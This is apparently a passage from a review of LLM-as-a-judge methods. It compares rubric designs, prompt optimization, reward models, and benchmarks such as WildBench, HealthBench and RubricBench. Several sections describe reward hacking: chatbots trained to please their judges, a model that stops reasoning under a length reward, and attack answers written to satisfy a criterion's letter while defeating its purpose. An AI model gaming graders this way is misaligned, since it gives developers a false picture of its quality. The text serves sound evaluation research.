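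The simplest method gives the judge the experts' rubric in a single prompt. The alternatives were to have a model rewrite the rubric, to split it into separate criteria or items, or to let a program called DSPy search for a better prompt. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the errors were:

| Test | Single rubric | Split rubric | Rewritten rubric | DSPy | Comparison grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.286 (Prometheus 2) |
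| HarmBench | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.436 | 0.469 | 0.346 (Prometheus 1) |
| BioTAQ | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.122 | not tested |
| TwistDNA | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.133 | 0.188 | 0.129 (GPT-4.1 nano) |

The single rubric was best or nearly best on every test. It also easily beat Prometheus, the learned evaluator, even though Prometheus was trained to follow whatever rubric the user supplies. Dev and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to Prometheus's older, weaker base model. As with Skywork-Critic, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of the model's age.

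The study's main result is that the single rubric reduced errors by 9 to 25 percentage points. Only the 25-point reduction comes from a comparison with a learned evaluator. The 9-point reduction is GPT-4.1's advantage on TwistDNA over GPT-4.1 nano, a smaller model given the same kind of prompt.

Grading one rubric item at a time sometimes helped weaker judges. On BioTAQ, it cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155, and both "mini" GPT models improved slightly. The two full-sized GPT models did a little better with the whole rubric in one prompt.

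Dev and colleagues advise against automatic prompt optimization unless there is evidence that it works in the field concerned, but their own results are more mixed than this advice suggests. On HarmBench, DSPy ruined GPT-4.1's grading but left the other four judges close to their single-rubric results. On TwistDNA, four models had exactly the same error after optimization, 0.188, which is unlikely to be chance. The new prompt may have led them all to give the same grades, whatever the agent had done. The rewritten rubric for HarmBench shows a similar pattern, with four models at 0.436 or 0.437. These prompts seem broken rather than slightly worse, and a quick look at the grades should reveal such a fault.

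DSPy also had no real grades to learn from. GPT-4.1 wrote artificial answers meant to deserve particular scores, and another OpenAI model checked them. The researchers suspect that the optimized prompts fit these artificial examples too closely. Salinas and colleagues, by contrast, used thousands of human votes in the search that produced JudgeArena's tuned prompt. The RAND results are therefore a good reason to start with a simple prompt and to distrust optimization on artificial data, but they are weaker evidence about optimization on real judgments.

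The team also hired three non-experts for each of two tests. GPT-4.1's error on the essays was three points lower than theirs, a statistically clear difference. The difference on BioTAQ was too small to be sure of. Grading 47 essays took a person about five hours and cost $300 at RAND's rates, compared with ten seconds and 19 cents for GPT-4.1. At a crowdsourcing site's rates, people would still cost about 400 times as much as the model.

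None of the five judges was a reasoning model, and all are now old. A current model might benefit more from a long, detailed rubric, or need one even less.

### What better judgments cost

Judging has become much cheaper since the first benchmarks. Arena-Hard's 1,000 judgments originally cost about $20 per model. In JudgeArena's test, the same number of judgments with the same prompt cost $1.14 using Gemini 3.1 Flash. Gemma with the tuned prompt cost 25 cents, while the two larger Qwen models cost 16 times as much as Gemma and agreed with voters no better.

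Extra computation can make a judge more accurate if it is used well. Jayarao and colleagues compared several ways of improving Qwen 3 4B on RewardBench. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt raised average accuracy by 4.5 points but took 8.2 times as much computation. Letting the model reason before its verdict raised accuracy by 10.5 points and took only 1.8 times as much.

Providing a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet also improved accuracy for fairly little extra computation. On the difficult chat questions, it raised Qwen's accuracy from 60.1% to 70.3% with about one and a half times the computation, apparently not counting Claude's. Reasoning did better, at 78.8%. With either method, the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on these questions, worse than chance.

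### Ranking models, filtering data and training

For ranking chatbots, a strong prompted judge is usually a better choice than a learned evaluator. The number of judgments is small, so cost hardly matters, and the judge has to evaluate answers from models newer than the learned evaluator's training data. A prompt is also easier for others to inspect and reuse.

A judge that helped train a chatbot should not also evaluate it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that the test becomes circular if judges from the same family supply both the training reward and the final score, because the chatbot may simply have learned to produce what those judges score highly. The survey recommends an unrelated judge, a separate set of human ratings or a task with answers that a program can check.

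Filtering data involves far more judgments. At JudgeArena's prices, a million comparisons would cost $250 with Gemma and $4,160 with the largest Qwen. A reward model is attractive here because it scores each answer without writing any text. In best-of-N sampling, a developer generates several answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. Smith and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench 2 were closely related to how well reward models did at best-of-N sampling.

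*Agent-as-a-Judge* points out that the result also depends on the available answers, since even a perfect evaluator can't find a good answer among eight bad ones. Rewards are comparable only within one prompt, so keeping the best answer to each prompt is safer than discarding every answer below a fixed reward.

Supplying a training reward is the most demanding use of an evaluator, because the chatbot keeps changing to get higher rewards and will find weaknesses that never came up in a test with fixed answers. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that among the best reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse chatbots. Its researchers built a larger test, with 18,593 prompts, and checked its results against chatbots they had trained. Smith and colleagues compared RewardBench 2 scores with results after this kind of training, and describe the scores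 as highly correlated with performance in later use.

Training can go wrong even with an evaluator that scores well on JudgeBench. The judge from the Indic project scores 88.3%, and its developers used it to train a chatbot for Indian languages. The chatbot improved in knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and left fewer answers empty or unfinished. But on tasks that called for English, the share of answers in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, often because the chatbot copied the Indian-language text it had been given.

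The judge also never saw the chatbot's hidden reasoning, so its verdicts didn't keep that reasoning at a useful length. When the developers added a reward for length, the chatbot stopped reasoning altogether. A target that discouraged both very short and very long reasoning still shortened it by 60% and lowered the chatbot's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, by more than 25 points. Mixing in problems whose answers a program could check didn't fix this either.

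## One rubric for all questions or a rubric for each

Per-question rubrics can cover details that the general criteria of MT-Bench and Arena-Hard leave out, but someone has to write and check thousands of criteria.

### One essay, two rubrics

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) built *WildBench*, an early benchmark with per-question rubrics, from 1,024 difficult requests by real chatbot users. One user asked for an essay on how the G20 summit affects the world economy and on the role of young people in shaping the future. The user wanted it to be poetic and full of facts, run to more than 1,200 words, and include references to ancient Indian history.

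Suppose a chatbot writes a graceful, factual essay that covers the main topics in 800 words but leaves out ancient India. Arena-Hard's prompt counts following instructions as part of helpfulness, so a careful judge should notice both problems. But nothing in the prompt points to them, and conciseness could even count in the short essay's favor. WildBench's checklist for this request includes these questions, in shortened form:

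- Does the essay have more than 1,200 words?
- Is the language poetic, with a large vocabulary?
- Does it include plenty of facts and data?
- Does it discuss the role of young people?
- Does it refer to ancient Indian history?
- Is it clearly organized?

The essay fails the first and fifth questions, and a judge that goes through the list can hardly miss either.

For each WildBench task, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus wrote a checklist of five to ten questions, which people reviewed. The judge still gives one overall score from 1 to 10, so it decides how much to deduct when a response fails one of the questions. When Lin and colleagues removed the checklists, the Pearson correlation between WildBench scores and Chatbot Arena ratings fell from 0.925 to 0.905, a small effect for so much extra text. Their main results give the correlation as 0.940 instead of 0.925, and they don't explain the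 difference, which is almost as large as the effect of the checklists.

### Arguments for a fixed rubric

Anyone can read Arena-Hard's prompt in a couple of minutes and decide whether they agree with it. Per-question rubrics are much harder to inspect. For *Prosa*, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 write 12,920 yes-or-no criteria for 1,000 conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. They removed 34.9% of these, some because all 16 tested models passed or all failed, and others because the verdict changed when the researchers repeated the test. That left 8,408 criteria, which few users of the benchmark will read.

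A fixed rubric also needs no labels and no extra work for a new question. A developer can change the standard for the whole benchmark with one sentence instead of revising the criteria for each question. However, Yorke's results suggest that the judge may not respond much to such a change.

A fixed rubric also holds every model to the same published standard, which is another argument for using one. A per-question rubric can do this too if it is written once, published and not changed. The standard becomes inconsistent when each judge writes new criteria as it goes, which greatly reduced agreement in Song and colleagues' experiments.

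Per-question rubrics can still give some questions more influence than others. Prosa's score is the share of all criteria that a model passes, so a question with 20 criteria counts four times as much as one with five.

### Arguments against a fixed rubric

General words such as "helpful" leave the judge to decide what a good answer needs. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*. They invented 12 cloud computing systems with known security problems and had three Claude models judge 24 correct and 48 flawed reports on them.

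When the judges had no criteria, all three passed every correct report, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 also passed every report that left out a real problem. When they used a general scale from 1 to 5 and a report needed a 5 to pass, Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. With six hand-written checks for each system, all three judges passed at least 95.8%.

Much of the disagreement on the general scale arose because some judges gave top marks more readily than others. In a pairwise comparison, a strict judge is strict with both answers, so this result matters more for MT-Bench's grades than for Arena-Hard's comparisons.

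Malaquias Junior and colleagues also found that judges agreed more when they had specific criteria to check. Three judges ranked the 16 models. When the judges gave each answer an overall score, the two that differed most put only seven models in the same place, although the average Spearman correlation was 0.986. When the judges answered yes or no to each criterion, 14 places matched, and all 16 matched after the researchers filtered the criteria.

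But the judges also saw the per-question criteria when they gave overall scores, so the improvement came from the separate yes-or-no verdicts, which a fixed rubric could also use. The perfect agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose the filters' criteria using the same judges and models. One filter removed any criterion that the lowest-ranked model passed and the top two failed, which helps preserve the existing order.

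A second objection is that no single list of criteria suits both a proof and a poem. Arena-Hard v2.0 already needs two versions of its prompt, and the one for stories still rewards conciseness. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods of generating reusable rubrics. Auto-Rubric produced criteria so narrow that only 3% applied to a typical prompt. AgentEval's four criteria applied 82% of the time, but they fitted prompts from a different dataset even better than the prompts they were meant for. They were evidently too general to capture anything specific to the task.

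MT-Bench's open-ended list lets a judge ignore creativity when it grades a proof, but the judge then has to choose the standard itself again.

Developers can also train a model to satisfy a public rubric without making its answers better. Roy and colleagues had one model write answers meant to score well on a criterion while defeating its purpose. With one set of 20 criteria, these answers fooled the judge 46% of the time. Specific criteria aren't necessarily safer, because they show more exactly what an answer needs to score well. Keeping some test questions secret would probably help more than switching to per-question rubrics.

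### Physicians' criteria in HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 medical conversations, each with its own criteria written by physicians. *WildBench* leaves the judge to weigh its checklist, but HealthBench gives every criterion between −10 and +10 points. Negative points are for things an answer should avoid, such as unsafe advice. A judge model decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score for one conversation is:

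score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points available

Suppose a user describes chest pain. An answer earns 10 points for recommending emergency care and 5 for asking about other symptoms, and loses 8 for suggesting exercise. An answer that recommends both emergency care and exercise, without asking about other symptoms, scores (10 − 8) / 15, or 13%. As *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains, a single conversation can have a negative score, but the benchmark limits the final average to between 0 and 1. Every conversation counts equally in that average, however many criteria it has.

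*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) used HealthBench to compare general and specific criteria. It tested whether several Qwen models preferred a good answer to a bad one when given no rubric, five general criteria such as accuracy and completeness, 37 criteria shared by many questions, or the criteria physicians wrote for that question. The physicians' criteria gave the best results. Judges often decided that both answers met the more general criteria, which produced many ties.

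The test strongly favored the specific criteria, though. Physicians wrote the good answers, while a Qwen model wrote the bad ones by following criteria from other, randomly chosen questions. A rubric written for the question should easily detect an answer that follows another question's criteria. We can't tell from this result how much specific criteria help when both answers address the question.

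### RubricBench

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made the comparison much harder. They selected 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets, looking for complicated requests, faulty reasoning and worse answers that seem appealing on the surface. The worse answer might be at least one and a half times as long as the better one, or have better formatting or a more confident tone.

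Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer combined their lists. The researchers then tested judges with no rubric, with a rubric the judge wrote itself, and with the experts' rubric:

| Judge model | No rubric | Own rubric | Expert rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
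| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Some judges did worse than guessing because the researchers chose pairs that would mislead them, so these aren't normal accuracy figures. The gap between the last two columns is more informative. It averages 26 percentage points, and the stronger judges still showed it.

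Extra computation didn't help GPT-4o mini, whose accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when the number of self-written rubrics increased from 4 to 32. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two criteria picked at random from each expert list.

The self-written rubrics often missed the main difficulty of a request. One user wanted Java code that would convert SQL queries to MongoDB's format and "handle all the cases". The experts' rubric required the answer to acknowledge that handling every case was unrealistic and to state which queries it supported. The model's rubric instead required particular software libraries, which led the judge to reject the answer that was honest about its limits.

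Another user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The experts wanted the chatbot to ask for the rate, while the model's rubric gave credit for a correct calculation at an invented rate of 3%. The experts' standard is debatable, since some users would rather have an example with a clearly stated assumption. A general rule that asking for clarification is better than guessing could also have produced the experts' verdict, and Arena-Hard's fixed prompt includes one.

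RubricBench shows that expert criteria are much better than no criteria or criteria the judge writes itself. It doesn't show how much better they would be than a good general prompt, because it doesn't include a carefully written fixed rubric like Arena-Hard's.

Expert criteria don't guarantee a correct verdict, either. In one case the rubric required complete replacement code. The judge noted that answer B didn't provide it, but chose B anyway for its better explanation.

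### Do model-written criteria carry over between models?

*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) had five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, write criteria for whole tasks rather than single questions. Each model produced five to eight criteria per task. For open-ended conversation, between 60% and 100% of a model's distinct criteria matched ones people had used. In RubricBench, where the criteria had to fit a single request, only 24% to 46% matched the experts'. Models seem to be fairly good at naming general qualities such as coherence, but much worse at working out what a particular answer needs.

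The researchers then gave the criteria from GPT-4o and Llama to all the models and measured agreement between the models' scores with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for unrelated scores. On conversations, the correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.81 for Llama's criteria. For GPT-4o's, they ranged from 0.40 for creativity to 0.78 for depth, although Siro and colleagues describe both sets as reaching about 0.7 to 0.8.

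On summaries of biomedical papers, every correlation was below 0.2. The judges couldn't apply criteria such as accuracy and use of terminology consistently, so the criteria helped little. With human-written criteria, the judges' Spearman correlations with human scores on these summaries were also low, between −0.09 and 0.30, so who wrote the criteria probably wasn't the main problem.

Examples may help a model write better criteria. Dhole found that Qwen3 14B wrote criteria closer to the physicians' when its prompt included rubrics from similar medical questions.

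### Criteria that ask for too much

A specific rubric can also check for the wrong things. In the security experiment by Asgari and colleagues, a model wrote 12 checks for each cloud system. Sonnet passed only 4.2% of the correct reports when it used these checks and 95.8% when it used the hand-written ones. It rejected every flawed report with either list. Many of the model's checks required something that wasn't part of the task, such as advice on how to fix the problem.

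The effect was so large partly because a report had to pass every check. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of correct reports, and the mistakes are independent, about 60% of correct reports pass (0.95¹⁰). With another model-written list, allowing one failed check raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%. HealthBench and Prosa avoid this problem because one missed criterion removes only part of the score.

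Asking a model to improve the rubric made it worse. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the hand-written checks four times and added its own requirements. The share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% in one trial and 11.1% in another. After seeing 36 reports labeled "pass" or "fail", Opus revised the model-written list that had passed 5.6% of correct reports, and the new version passed more than 80% of them.

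The hand-written checks had an advantage because their author knew which flaws the reports contained, but they caught none of the 12 reports that left out a problem the author hadn't anticipated. The labeled examples led Opus to add a general check for any other real weakness, and with it Sonnet caught all 12. A per-question rubric may therefore need a general criterion for flaws its author didn't think of.

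### Predicting the verdict without the answer

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge's verdict can be predicted from the wording of the criterion. A small judge, Qwen2.5 7B, decided whether answers from four chatbots met HealthBench's criteria. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict those decisions from the criterion alone, without the conversation or the answer. Its balanced accuracy, which gives passes and fails equal weight, was between 80% and 88%, compared with 50% for guessing.

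This isn't necessarily a fault, because some criteria are harder to meet than others, just as an exam question about a rare disease will get more wrong answers than one about the common cold. A classifier can learn which criteria weak chatbots usually fail, even if the judge reads every answer carefully.

The researchers therefore tested the judge more directly on 493 criteria. For each criterion, another model wrote one answer that met it and one that violated it. The judge got both right in 37.7% of cases, only a little better than the 25% expected from random guessing. It got both wrong in 17.8% of cases and gave the two answers the same verdict in the rest.

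They also reversed the meaning of the criteria and kept the answers the same. The verdict changed as expected for 16.8% of the answers from Gemma and 32.2% of those from Llama. Most of the other answers failed both versions. That can be correct, since an answer that never mentions a dose gives neither the right dose nor the wrong one.

These tests are strong evidence against using this judge, which is small and old. But stronger models can still have trouble judging single criteria. *RubricEval* (2026), a benchmark for this skill, reports that GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 struggled with its hard cases.

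### Testing a rubric through its judge

A rubric can look sensible and still produce bad verdicts. Roy and colleagues give the example of a shop that accepts returns of electronics within 30 days. A judge told to reward "helpful, factual, and clear" answers might give a high score to a fluent reply that promises 60 days. They therefore treat a judge with a particular rubric as a separate measuring instrument, and test it in four ways:

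- **Structure:** each criterion covers one behavior, is concrete and doesn't contradict itself.
- **Reliability:** verdicts stay similar across judges, repeated runs and rewordings.
- **Preference fit:** the judge predicts which answers people chose.
- **Robustness:** answers that defeat a criterion's purpose don't get high scores.

In the last test, an attacking model writes 500 answers for each criterion. An attack succeeds if the judge scores an answer at least 7 out of 10 and another model confirms that the answer violates the criterion's purpose.

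The table has results for three existing methods, including Inverse CAI, which derives principles from human preferences, and three versions of PReMISE's own rubric. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

| Rubric | Agreement between judges | Successful attacks | Human choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 33% | 68.2% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 52% | 67.5% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 30% | 68.7% |
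| PReMISE, original | 0.53 | 46% | 65.0% |
| PReMISE, criteria reselected | 0.50 | 43% | 68.6% |
| PReMISE, criteria rewritten | 0.52 | 36% | 64.9% |

Judges using Inverse CAI's criteria agreed well with each other, but the attacks succeeded more than half the time, so agreement between judges is a poor test of whether a rubric is hard to exploit.

Of the two repairs to PReMISE, only reselection improved the predictions. It kept only criteria on which people's preferred answers usually scored higher, so it would drop a brevity criterion if short answers won only half the time. The other repair, rewriting, made the criteria harder to exploit by adding exceptions and limits on the maximum score.

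The attack figures are approximate because human reviewers agreed with only 72.7% of the exploits the model had confirmed. The reselected rubric made Qwen3 32B, the smallest of the three judges used for the predictions, less accurate than it was with no rubric.

A simpler test uses answers already labeled correct or flawed. Asgari and colleagues recommend reporting separately how many correct answers pass and how many flawed ones fail. Their first model-written list passed 5.6% of correct reports and rejected 98.6% of flawed ones. If 90% of the test reports were flawed, the list's overall accuracy would be 89%, even though it rejected almost every correct one.

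They also measure what each check contributes. If a flawed report fails two checks, each gets half the credit for catching it, and if a correct report fails two, each gets half the blame. A check should stay if it is the only one that catches a particular flawed report. When models reviewed their own rubrics, they deleted 186 checks, of which 78 had been the only one to catch a flawed report and only two had failed a correct one.

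### Which tasks suit which design

Per-question rubrics work best when experts can say in advance what a good answer must contain, as in medical advice or a security report. The judge should look for each required point in the answer. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared this point-by-point checking with two other methods on ASQA, a set of questions whose answers must cover several points. Checking each point of a reference answer was 12.5 to 21.3 percentage points more accurate than an overall judgment, and used 28% to 29% more tokens.

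Checking the claims in a chatbot's answer one by one did worse than judging the answer as a whole, because it makes it easy to overlook what the answer left out. It did better on common misconceptions, where one false claim can decide the judgment. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites Zhang's work as a warning that breaking a judgment into parts doesn't always improve it.

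It is also unclear whether the judge should consider all the criteria together or one at a time. RAND's full-sized graders usually did at least as well with the whole rubric in one prompt, but *RubricEval* found that judging one criterion at a time was more accurate for instruction following. A developer should probably try both.

For everyday chatbot questions, model-written checklists have given mixed results. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, tested eight judges with six kinds of checklist, all written by GPT-4o. Using the checklists only when a judge's repeated verdicts disagreed made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist for pairwise comparisons, but in none for single-answer grading. No kind of checklist was best for every judge, so a fixed rubric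 is a reasonable default for general chat when no expert criteria are available.

Creative writing is the hardest kind of work to judge with a checklist. An essay on the G20 can meet requirements for 1,200 words, plenty of data and a reference to ancient India and still be dull. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no criteria may not capture differences in quality in such subjective work. A judge could use a checklist for the length and required topics, then compare the writing as a whole.
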